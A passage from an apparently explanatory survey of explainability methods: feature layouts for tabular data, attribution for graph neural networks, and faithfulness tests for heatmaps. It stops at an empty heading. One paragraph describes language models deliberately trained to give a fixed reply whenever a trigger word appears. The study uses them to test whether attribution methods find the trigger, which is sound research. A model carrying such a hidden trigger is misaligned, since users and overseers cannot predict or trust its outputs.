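The accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the layout either. In *Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers*, Ersavas, Smith and Mattick (2024) folded each row of a cancer table into a square, with one gene per pixel and no attempt to put similar genes together. Their method, DeepMapper, was 97.5% accurate, compared with 97.6% for DeepInsight on the same data. They also scrambled the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, using the same rearrangement for every picture, and a network still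 recognised the digits with only 2–3% lower accuracy.

Giving each column its own pixel also makes Grad-CAM unnecessary, because a method that scores single pixels then scores single columns. Ersavas and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 18,225 columns, only two of which differed between the classes, and the pixel scores picked out both. In *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets*, Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues (2026) also score genes with integrated gradients. Their method, Dynomap, learns where to place the genes while it learns to predict, because they think a layout fixed in advance cannot adapt to the task. It identified cancer subtypes from 4,000 genes with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for TabM, a neural network designed for tables. The two were almost equal at telling cancer from healthy samples, at 93.0% and 92.9%.

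### Different layouts, different explanations

A layout depends on choices that have nothing to do with the row being explained. Mamdouh and colleagues point out that t-SNE is partly random and sensitive to its settings, so it can place the same columns differently each time it is run. The DeepFeature study tried several layouts. Accuracy ranged from 96.6% to 97.9% across them, but the number of genes selected for each type of cancer was between 930 and 1,450 with one layout and between 24 and 621 with another.

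Malware images show a similar effect. Bhavikatti and Stamp drew the same 17,000 malicious programs as eight types of picture. Two of the types contain the same counts of neighbouring bytes, arranged in a square in one and a circle in the other. The networks trained on these two types were about equally accurate, at 60.1% and 60.9%, but their heatmaps scored 0.106 for the square and 0.229 for the circle on faithfulness. This score is higher when revealing a heatmap's hottest pixels restores the prediction and deleting them destroys it. The networks were trained separately, so some of the gap may come from training. The study also measured how stable the heatmaps were when the pictures contained noise, but not whether the two layouts highlighted the same bytes.

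*TL-RL-FusionNet* (2026), a study of ransomware detection, shuffled a 10 × 10 grid of columns five times to test detection accuracy, not the explanations.

At least one study has tested the explanations directly. Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, arranged gene expression data in different gene orders and trained image networks to recognise 82 types of normal and cancerous tissue from it. Gene order did not affect accuracy, but the 100 highest-scoring genes overlapped less between networks trained on different orders than between networks trained on the same order. The test covered eight attribution methods, including two that combine Grad-CAM with finer gradient maps. It did not use layouts from DeepInsight or IGTD, and there seems to be no comparable test for VG-TIE.

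Some of the instability had other causes. For most methods, the scores changed considerably even when Zhao and colleagues explained the same network twice. A plain gradient should be identical each time, so some random part of the network, such as dropout, was probably still switched on. Averaging over repeated runs and several networks made the lists much more reproducible. But for the image networks, the averaged lists had no genes in common with the lists from before averaging, so it is doubtful that either shows which genes any single network used.

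Zhao and colleagues also trained fully connected networks, which don't need a layout. These were about as accurate as the image networks (median 97.8% versus 97.2%). After averaging, more than 90% of the top 100 genes were the same between repetitions for most methods.

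## How are nodes, edges and paths scored in a graph?

The nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule, have real neighbours, unlike table columns, which need an invented layout. But the same graph can be drawn in many ways. One drawing of a social network may group the highlighted members in a corner while another scatters them across the page, even though their scores are the same.

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a vector for each node, which for an atom might encode its element. In every layer, each node adds up its neighbours' vectors and its own, and a small network C turns the sum into the node's new vector:

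Z = ΛH

H′ = C(Z)

H has one row per node. Λ lists the connections, including a self-loop for each node. After the last layer, a readout step combines all the node vectors into the output.

Dimethyl ether, without its hydrogens, is a path of three atoms, C–O–C. Suppose each carbon starts with the number 1 and the oxygen with 2. Each layer replaces every atom's number with the sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers, and the output is the total over all three atoms after two layers.

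| | First carbon | Oxygen | Second carbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| After layer 2 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 24 |

Ethanol has the same atoms in a different order, C–C–O, and the same model outputs 22. Only the connections differ, so the evidence may be in edges or larger structures as well as in nodes and their features.

### Colouring the atoms

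The simplest methods treat the starting vectors as the input. Pope and colleagues took this approach in 2019 when they adapted several image methods, including Grad-CAM, to graph networks. If an atom's vector has separate entries for its element and its charge, each entry gets a score, and the sum of these scores sets the atom's colour. In the example, gradient×input gives scores of 5, 14 and 5, which total 24.

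In Grad-CAM for graphs, nodes replace grid positions. Each atom usually keeps its own row through all the layers, so there is no coarse map to enlarge. In this example, the scores are 7, 10 and 7. The carbons score higher than before because their last-layer numbers already include some of the oxygen's. With two layers, an atom's colour reflects its surroundings up to two bonds away.

A molecule with coloured atoms is the closest graph equivalent of an image heatmap, because chemists draw molecules by shared conventions and recognise the parts. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows a molecule that can cause mutations. The paper's method found strong evidence in a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) together with the carbon ring next to it, a combination that laboratory studies also link to mutations. Scores for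 single atoms missed this joint contribution. A chemist can confirm that this explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model's computation.

### Masks over the bonds

GNNExplainer, also from 2019, scores edges. It looks for a subgraph S that shares as much information as possible with the prediction Y:

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Here H stands for uncertainty. H(Y) is the same for every subgraph, so the aim is to make the network as certain as possible of its prediction from the subgraph alone. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer learns a mask over the edges, much as Dynamask does over the readings of a time series. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, describe this as finding the scores R that maximise

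f(σ(R) ⊙ Λ)

where σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A penalty on the size of the mask keeps the explanation short. Without it, the mask for dimethyl ether would keep both bonds, because each of them raises the output.

These masks have no sign either. A bond with a mask value of 0.5 is unlike anything in the training data, and such partial edges can introduce evidence that the original graph didn't contain. PGExplainer reduces this problem by training a separate network to predict masks that are close to all-or-nothing. The trained network can then explain new graphs without optimising a mask for each one. GraphMask instead masks the messages passed between nodes.

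### Scoring a group of atoms

SubgraphX (2021) gives a whole subgraph one Shapley value. There are too many subgraphs to score them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which removes nodes step by step and mostly explores removals that have led to high scores.

In the example, the model outputs 12 for the group made up of the first carbon and the oxygen, 1 for the second carbon alone, and 24 for the whole molecule. The group therefore adds 12 if it comes before the second carbon and 23 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. This assumes that a missing atom disappears along with its bonds. If the atom stays in place with its number set to 0, the group's Shapley value is 19.

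### Following walks through the layers

A node score can't show whether an atom matters by itself or because of what it is connected to. According to Schnake and colleagues, this is because a GNN uses the connections again in every layer, so its output depends on products of connections, one from each layer. Their method, GNN-LRP, scores each of these products.

The unit is a walk, which is a route from the input to the last layer that visits one node per layer and may stay in place by using a self-loop. GNN-LRP passes relevance backwards as ordinary LRP does, but keeps each route separate instead of adding up everything that arrives at a node. With one number per node, the part of a walk's relevance that goes from node K back to node J is

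R(J, K, …) = [ λ_JK h_J w / Σ_I λ_IK h_I w ] · R(K, …)

where λ is the strength of the connection, h the node's number and w the layer's weight. In the full rule, a setting called γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, which makes the scores less noisy.

The oxygen's final value of 10 shows how this works:

1. The 10 is the sum of the layer-1 numbers 3, 4 and 3, so the three atoms receive 3, 4 and 3.
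2. The 4 that went through the oxygen is the sum of the starting numbers 1, 2 and 1. The walk C→O→O therefore scores 1, and O→O→O scores 2.

Even this three-atom path has 17 walks. A walk whose middle stop is a carbon can start at either of two atoms and end at either of two, so each carbon is the middle stop of four walks. The oxygen is the middle stop of nine, because those walks can start and end at any of the three atoms. Ten of the walks start at a carbon and score 1 each, and seven start at the oxygen and score 2 each, for a total of 24.

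Adding up the walks by their first atom gives 5, 14 and 5 again. But only one of the oxygen's walks stays on the oxygen, and it scores 2, so the other 12 points depend on the oxygen's bonds. Walks also show in which layer information crossed a bond. The carbon's number crosses in the first layer in C→O→O and in the second layer in C→C→O.

The extra detail helps predict what happens when part of the molecule is missing. The second carbon has a node score of only 5, yet deleting it cuts the output from 24 to 12. The walks that avoid it add up to exactly 12. In a real network, which has nonlinear functions, such predictions are only approximate.

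Schnake and colleagues tested this on seven networks. They built up each graph one node at a time, always adding the node that should raise the output most according to the scores, and averaged the output over all the steps. The table shows four of the networks (higher is better). Two classify artificial graphs, one rates the sentiment of sentences from their grammatical structure, and the fourth, SchNet, predicts a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its charge is spread.

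| Network | Node scores from LRP | GNNExplainer | GNN-LRP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, GIN | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 1.39 |
| Artificial graphs, spectral network | 1.39 | 1.30 | 2.29 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 19.58 | 20.23 | 20.05 | 15.27 |
| Dipole moment, SchNet | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.38 |

GNN-LRP was best on six of the seven networks and narrowly lost to GNNExplainer on sentiment. When the task was to remove nodes while changing the output as little as possible, it was best on all seven. Its lead over GNNExplainer was often small, so a simple edge mask may be enough for some purposes.

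### Keeping the number of walks under control

The same three atoms have 41 walks with three layers and 1,393 with seven. Schnake and colleagues suggest first scoring walks between groups of nodes and splitting only the most relevant ones, or abandoning a walk once its relevance falls below a threshold.

When the user only wants the score of a group, defined as the sum of the scores of the walks that stay inside it, Xiong and colleagues compute it without listing the walks. At each layer, their method adds up the relevance that reaches each node in the group and drops whatever goes outside. In the example, the first carbon and the oxygen start with 7 and 10. One layer down they have 6 and 8, and at the input they have 4 and 8. The total of 12 equals the sum of the scores of the eight separate walks inside the group.

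For a group of n nodes and a network of L layers, computation now grows with L · n² instead of nᴸ. For groups of five nodes in 25-node graphs, the time fell from 224 milliseconds to 4 milliseconds with a three-layer network, and from 142 seconds to 10 milliseconds with a seven-layer network.

The definition ignores every walk that leaves the group, even briefly. Xiong and colleagues therefore add a setting α, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a walk's score once for every stop outside the group. Walks that never touch the group don't count. For the carbon and oxygen, the score is 12 with α = 0, 16.5 with α = 0.5 and 23 with α = 1. The score at α = 0 is what the group outputs alone, and the score at α = 1 is how much the output falls without the group. These measure different things, so it makes sense that the best α varied between their tests. With α tuned for each test, the method beat GNNExplainer,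 gradients and Grad-CAM in six of eight comparisons, although tuning on the test itself makes the result look better than it would in ordinary use.

Users who want to see individual walks can search for only the strongest ones. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to do this without an exponential amount of computation. The search is exact for walks between single neurons and approximate for walks between nodes. The strongest walks may still leave out most of the output. In the example, where the output is 24, no walk accounts for more than 2.

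### Planted motifs

Many tests add a small pattern, or motif, to random graphs and check whether the explanation highlights it. In the popular BA-2motifs dataset, each graph has 25 nodes, five of which form either a ring or a "house", a square with a triangular roof. The network has to classify each graph by its motif.

In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) measured the overlap between the highlighted nodes and the motif as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. GIN and GAT are standard graph networks. ProtGNN compares the graph with learned prototypes, and KerGNN compares each node's neighbourhood with small learned graphs.

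| Network | Accuracy | Overlap: GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 99.6% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| GAT | 92.4% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| ProtGNN | 100.0% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| KerGNN | 99.4% | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Highlighting all 25 nodes would give an overlap of 0.20, and several of these results are no better. The results are also slightly inflated, because Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off between highlighted and other nodes that gave the most overlap.

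The explanations could be correct despite the low overlap. As with planted words and signals, the network may not rely on the motif, which Faber and colleagues warned about in 2021. In BA-2motifs, for example, a house is a five-node ring with one extra edge. A network could identify a house from only the two nodes that this edge joins, and a perfectly faithful explanation would then have an overlap of 2/5 = 0.4. For graphs with a ring, the evidence would be the absence of that edge, which highlighting nodes can't show.

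### Cutting out a subgraph

Fidelity scores don't require a planted motif. One score measures how much the prediction changes when the highlighted part is removed, and the other measures how much it changes when only that part is kept. Like the deletion test, both give the model unfamiliar inputs. For example, a nitro group on its own isn't a molecule, and five nodes on their own are much smaller than any graph in BA-2motifs.

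Proszewska and Siddharth replace the single cut with many random edits. They test whether an explanation is sufficient by sampling subgraphs that contain all of it and varying amounts of the rest of the graph, then counting how often the predicted class stays the same. To test whether it is necessary, they sample subgraphs without it and count how often the class changes. The published formula for the second test is looser than the paper's description because it also admits samples that lack only one highlighted node.

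The edits reduce the problem of unfamiliar graphs but don't remove it, and the results don't always agree with the planted motifs. ProtGNN's explanations did better than those of the two kernel-based networks on sufficiency and necessity, but on BA-2motifs their overlap with the planted motifs was only 0.33, compared with 0.49 for GKNN, one of the kernel-based networks. Both results can hold because sufficiency and necessity measure which parts of the graph the prediction depends on, while overlap measures how closely the explanation matches what the benchmark's designers planted.

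### Training new networks with the explanations

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, test explanations by using them to train new networks. They argue that if an explanation identifies the true cause of a label, a network that relies on that explanation should be more accurate on unfamiliar graphs. During training, they penalise the network for large gradients at nodes the explanation marks as irrelevant. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the resulting percentage change in accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs.

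The study used two artificial datasets with planted triangles or pentagons and two sets of molecules with expert annotations. It divided each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the other three. Covering four types of network and eight explanation methods, with repeated runs, required training 11,200 models.

Training with the known correct explanations gave a positive EGS, from 0.01% to 10.58%, in all 32 published results for GAT networks on two properties per dataset. Each result is the best of the three test quarters, so about 28 of the 32 would be positive even if the explanations had no effect and each quarter were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, independently of the others. The larger gains are therefore stronger evidence that the training helps than the fact that all 32 results are positive.

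The eight explanation methods did worse than the correct explanations. On molecules that cause mutations, most had a positive EGS but scored well below the expert annotations, and gradient×input made the new networks worse in two of the four settings. On the triangle data, the test finds the most common connected piece among each method's highlighted nodes and marks every occurrence as important. This piece was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so no node counted as irrelevant and the training was the same as without an explanation. Many methods therefore scored exactly zero.

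EGS also gives higher scores to explanations that reflect the data than to those that reflect the model. If the original network relied on a misleading clue, a method that faithfully highlighted that clue would get a low EGS.

### Comparing with random edges

A more basic check is whether the highlighted edges matter more than edges chosen at random. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on eight graph models and eight node classification datasets in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*. They scored each edge by adding the sizes of the gradients at its two ends. They then masked the top 10% of the edges within two steps of the node, and separately masked all the others. Their measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, is high if masking the top edges lowers the model's confidence and masking the others doesn't.

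Averaged over the datasets, the gradient scores beat random edges by 31.3 points for GFT, 27.2 for GraphSAGE and 24.3 for GIT. For the other five models, the lead was 14 points or less. Some leads on individual datasets were very small, such as GAT's 2.0 points on product ratings, with an uncertainty of 4.0, and 0.2 points on a dataset of crowd workers.

On the crowd-worker data, GAT's confidence stayed the same even when Guo and colleagues kept only a random tenth of the edges. GAT hardly used the edges, so any method of scoring them would have had little to detect, and the gradient probably wasn't the problem. In other cases, the problem may be how they built the scores, because an edge between two influential nodes gets a high score even if no important information passes along it.

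Guo and colleagues also compared the effect of removing the highest-scoring 20% of atoms from molecules with that of removing random atoms. For GCN, another standard graph network, removing the highest-scoring atoms had a larger effect by 59.9 points on a set of toxicity tests, but by only 2.6 points on a dataset of molecules tested against HIV. For BGRL, which first learns from unlabelled graphs, the difference was 37.4 points on the toxicity tests and 33.9 on the HIV dataset. The same scoring method can therefore be informative for one network and dataset but close to random for another.

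## How can a heatmap be tested when nobody can check it by eye?

Most people can't tell whether a heatmap of an engine recording or a loan application is right, so researchers test heatmaps by calculation. They delete the highlighted parts and rerun the model, retrain it without those parts, plant a signal in a known place, or scramble the model's weights. Each test checks something different, and a heatmap can pass one and fail another.

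### Deleting the highlighted parts

Two deletion measures take their usual names from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text models by DeYoung and colleagues. If p is the model's probability for its original prediction, x the text and r the highlighted words, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good heatmap has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction collapses without the highlighted words. Its sufficiency is close to zero, because those words alone preserve the prediction. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "moving", and the heatmap highlights only "superb". The scores depend on what the model needs:

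| The model needs | Whole review | Without "superb" | Only "superb" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| either word | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| both words | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The heatmap is complete only for the first model. Sufficiency alone would miss the problem in the second row, and comprehensiveness alone would miss the one in the third. The two fidelity scores for graphs work the same way.

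A drop in probability can also mean that the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) show a time series for which the predicted probability fell from 1 to 0 after two replacements, whichever readings they replaced first. Someone who replaced only the highest-scoring readings would have concluded that the heatmap was excellent.

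The usual safeguard is to delete in both orders. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves:

degradation score = average of (p after deleting lowest scores first − p after deleting highest scores first)

If the probability goes 0.9, 0.8 in one order and 0.5, 0.1 in the other, the score is (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55. If a bad replacement value makes both curves fall identically, the score is zero. A negative score means that the heatmap has the order backwards. But the subtraction removes only the damage that both orders share. A model may react quite differently to the flat stretch left by zeroing one block of a smooth signal than to the spikes left by zeroing scattered readings.

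Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan argue that value zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time, should in theory be unbeatable when the test measures changes in probability. They therefore counted how often the predicted label flipped instead, and value zeroing still had the best average on Llama-3.1-8B. "Unbeatable" is too strong, because scores from single deletions can't show the effect of deleting several tokens together, as the results of leave-one-out on long film reviews suggest.

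### What to put in the gap

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, ran the same deletion test with different replacement values. The table shows average degradation scores for InceptionTime, a convolutional network, on Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from chip production. The data have a mean of zero, so replacing readings with zero also replaces them with the average. "Inverse" subtracts each reading from the highest one in the series.

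| Replacement | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.278 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| Inverse | 0.244 | 0.093 | 0.072 |
| Mean of nearby readings | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.067 |
| Random noise | −0.204 | −0.098 | 0.177 |

Occlusion is the best of the three with zeros and the worst with noise, although the network and the heatmaps are the same. Some of its lead with zeros may be circular, if occlusion also used zeros to compute its scores.

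Šimić and colleagues recommend testing with many replacement values and giving more weight to those that clearly separate the methods' high and low scores. In their worked example, occlusion ranks first with random noise and integrated gradients ranks first with the series mean. The best method reaches only 0.049 with noise but 0.451 with the mean, on a scale from 0 to 1. They weight each ranking by the square of that number, so the mean counts about 85 times as much and integrated gradients ranks first overall. This protects against replacements that ruin every prediction, but it gives the most influence to whichever replacement gives any method the highest number, which isn't necessarily the most realistic replacement.

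*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* replaces the highlighted readings with four kinds of values, which are either constant or noisy and either local or global. It then measures how much worse a committee of other classifiers, trained on the same data, performs. This test shows whether the highlighted readings are useful for the task, but the explained model may not have used them.

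A test can hide a word in a text by replacing it with a mask token, a zero vector or an "unknown word" token, or by leaving it out. The mask token is not always the safest choice. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues planted pairs of telltale words in short film reviews and tested whether LIME could find them when applied to BERT. When LIME hid words behind the unknown-word token, 88% of its top-ranked words were planted ones, compared with 62% for the mask token. Leaving words out was worse on average than either. They think the mask token probably did worse than the unknown-word token because BERT sees the mask token in its first round of training but not when it learns the classification task.

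The choice of baseline made an even larger difference to integrated gradients. When each long review contained one planted word, the method ranked that word first in 99% of cases with a mask-token baseline, 59% with a zero vector and 28% with the padding token that fills up short texts.

### When one class passes and another fails

An average deletion score can hide a complete failure on one class. On FordA, a set of engine recordings with two classes, occlusion scored 0.205 for InceptionTime when zeros replaced the deleted values. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores, which left −0.001. For two equally common classes, this result is the lower of the two scores, so one class scored about zero and the other about 0.41.

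The average therefore depends on the mix of classes. The same heatmaps would score about 0.37 if 90% of the test set belonged to the first class, and about 0.04 if 10% did. The replacement values with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes, and this pattern held across both networks and most attribution methods.

Baer and colleagues suspect that a classifier learns to associate certain values with a class. If it treats flat stretches as a sign of class 0, replacing readings with zeros can't weaken a prediction of class 0, however good the heatmap is. Their tests replacing readings with constants from −2 to 2 fit this idea, because the results depended strongly on the constant and were often best at 0.5 for the engine recordings. They advise reporting results by class and using several replacements that push the prediction in different directions.

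In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used artificial data to look for the conditions that produce these differences. They added a level shift, pulse, wave or trend at a random position in 150 steps of noise. The classes differed only in the pattern's strength (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps), which gave eight datasets. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion on these datasets.

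The heatmaps overlapped better with the planted pattern for the class with the stronger or longer pattern on seven of the eight datasets. The deletion test gave better scores to the other class on six of them. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. Baer and colleagues conclude that a model's sensitivity to deletions is a poor guide to whether a heatmap highlights the right place.

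The experiment shows that simple differences in strength or length are enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't settle which measure to believe. When one class has 30 steps of a pattern and the other has 60, the pattern's absence from the other 30 steps is also evidence for the shorter class, and those steps lie outside its planted window. The deletion test also replaced 30 steps for one class and 60 for the other, so the two scores aren't fully comparable.

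### Keeping the same amount of text

For language models, a "soft" deletion test scales each token's score to between 0 and 1 and keeps the token with that probability. It sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero, then measures how much the next-token probabilities change. In this test, sufficiency is the share of the change caused by a blank prompt that the kept tokens prevent, so higher is better. Comprehensiveness is the change caused by removing high-scoring tokens, relative to the change caused by a blank prompt.

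A method with higher average scores keeps more tokens, however good or bad the scores are. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and Chan found that random scores kept 80 tokens on average, integrated gradients 18 and value zeroing 8. Random scores ranked second of eight methods on sufficiency, and value zeroing ranked last.

They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The second set is the square of the first and ranks the tokens identically, but the methods would keep 1.5 and 1.07 tokens on average. With a target of 0.357, α is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, which makes their scores the same. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve.

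For both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, this correction moved random scores to last place on IMDb sufficiency and value zeroing to first or second. Averaged over five datasets, no method was clearly best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own combination of gradients and attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. It also led on Llama-3.1-70B, but only by 0.420 to 0.416 over plain attention weights. Huang and Chan had chosen the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses based on its results on these same measures, so such a small lead is weak evidence that it is better.

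Random scores averaged 0.377 on comprehensiveness for the 70B model, slightly better than DeepLIFT, gradient×input and integrated gradients. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan leave open whether the heatmaps are poor or a model can't do much with scattered words. The correction equalises how much text remains, but the altered prompts still contain zero vectors that no real text would produce.

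### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2019 to deal with unfamiliar inputs. It deletes the highest-scoring parts of every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with such gaps, a fall in accuracy means that useful information was removed.

But that information was useful to the new model, which may use different features from the old one. Suppose column x₂ of a table is an exact copy of x₁, and a model that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate. A faithful heatmap highlights only x₁. If ROAR deletes x₁, the new model learns to use x₂ and is still 95% accurate, so the heatmap seems wrong. An unfaithful heatmap that highlights both columns leads ROAR to delete both, and accuracy drops sharply. ROAR therefore gives the unfaithful heatmap a better score,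 and real text and signals contain a lot of such repetition.

The gaps can also reveal the class. If a method always highlights the start of positive reviews and the end of negative ones, the new model can predict the class from the position of the gaps alone. A later variant reduces this leak by filling the gaps with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to detect.

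Retraining is also a lot of work, since testing ten methods at five deletion levels with five repetitions requires 250 new models. An alternative is to add the test's noise to the original training data, so that the noise isn't new to the model under study. Šimić and colleagues object that this doesn't help someone who has to explain a finished model.

### Planted words and signals

If a tester plants a signal in the data and the model uses it, the tester knows what the heatmap should highlight. Bastings and colleagues, who took this condition into account, enlarged training sets of short reviews, long reviews and toxic comments by 20% each, adding examples whose label depended only on invented words. In the simplest version, one word decided the label. In the second, that word counted only if another word was also present. In the third, the order of two words decided the label.

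They then tested the models on examples that all contained the clue, and the models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were right only half the time on the same examples, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked words that were planted, for short reviews.

| Method | LSTM: one word | Word in context | Ordered pair | BERT: one word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
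|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient×input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 72 | 83 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

The length of the gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, but on two-word clues in an LSTM it scored the same as a method that finds one word and misses the other. Gradient×input did well on LSTMs and poorly on BERT. A method that does well on one network or one kind of clue may therefore do poorly on another, even when the text stays the same.

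*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a Python package that generates such tests for time series. It adds a pattern to a background, records the window of time steps the pattern occupies and scores the heatmap against that window. Its measures can disagree. Suppose the window covers 3 of 10 steps, and a heatmap gives 5 points to one step inside it, none to the other two and 1 point to each of five steps outside. The heatmap passes the simplest test because its highest score is inside the window. Half of the total score is also inside, but only one of the three highest-scoring steps is.

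High accuracy doesn't prove that the model relies on the whole window. Šimić and colleagues raise the same objection to the 70-dataset benchmark. Baer also warns that the generator itself may leave unintended clues.

The level-shift data in the class experiment probably contain a clue to the class outside the window. Baer and colleagues standardised every series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 2 over 60 of the 150 steps raises the mean by 0.8, so the background sits at about −0.57 after standardising, compared with about −0.31 for a shift over 30 steps. A network could tell the classes apart from the background alone, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight the steps outside the window. This was the only dataset where the heatmaps for the longer class overlapped with the window hardly better than chance.

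### Models built by hand

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) set the weights of small networks directly, so there is no doubt about what each one uses. Each network does one thing, such as adding up weighted columns or letting one column cancel another. The arithmetic tasks for LSTMs had the same purpose, but those networks had to learn the task. The table shows the mean squared error of the scores, where lower is better.

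| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling columns | Interacting columns | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.899 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 |

Gradient×input fails on meaningful zeros because it multiplies the gradient by the input value, which gives every zero a score of zero. KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them on cancelling columns probably comes from the settings or the approximation.

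A network's weights don't always determine the correct scores. Lee and colleagues derived their correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. When columns interact, as in the example neuron, there are several defensible ways to divide the credit, so a method that uses a different one from theirs is given an error even though its scores are also defensible.

These tests are most useful for checking software. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none, because the popular library Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. When Lee and colleagues corrected this, the error fell to zero.

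They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The error of integrated gradients on cancelling columns was 0.060 on these networks, compared with 0.175 on the hand-built one, which had therefore exaggerated the weakness. The error may have fallen because a trained network spreads the cancelling over many neurons.

For text, they trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B to give a fixed reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that responded more reliably, occlusion put 100% of the score on the trigger, sampled Shapley values put 67%, and integrated gradients put 4%. In the other version, the five methods ranked in the same order, but occlusion put only 8% of the score on the trigger.

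Passing a planted or hand-built test is weak evidence that a heatmap method will work on real data, where the clues are unknown and often overlap. Failing one is more informative, as long as the tester has confirmed that the model uses the signal. The most practical use of these tests, and the one Bastings and colleagues had in mind, is to help developers choose a method. A developer who suspects a certain kind of clue can plant a similar one, train the same type of network and see which method finds it.

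### Scrambled weights and expert markings

A parameter-randomisation check replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output, and recomputes the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied the check to 12 methods on a network that detects atrial fibrillation in heartbeat recordings. Most heatmaps lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from three gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation) kept some.

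Two of these three, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, did very well in a deletion test. Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 30% of each recording with interpolated values and measured the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area fell from above 0.95 to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad and 0.65 with the plain gradient, but only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation check.

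The results are compatible. A network with random weights may still respond more to the tall spike of a heartbeat than to the flat line after it, so some resemblance can remain even if the method isn't at fault. The check can detect a heatmap that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful, since a method that computed meaningless numbers from the weights would also pass.

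Agreement with human annotations measures plausibility. Bastings and colleagues recount that BERT models trained on IMDb largely ignore the text of a review if it states a rating such as "3 out of 10". A person asked to mark the evidence would probably also mark the complaints about the plot, so a heatmap that highlights only the rating would be correct but agree poorly with the person's annotations. The subject–verb benchmark has a milder form of this problem. Human annotations are more useful for checking whether a model reasons as experts do, once other tests have shown that the heatmaps are faithful.

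### How much the methods disagree

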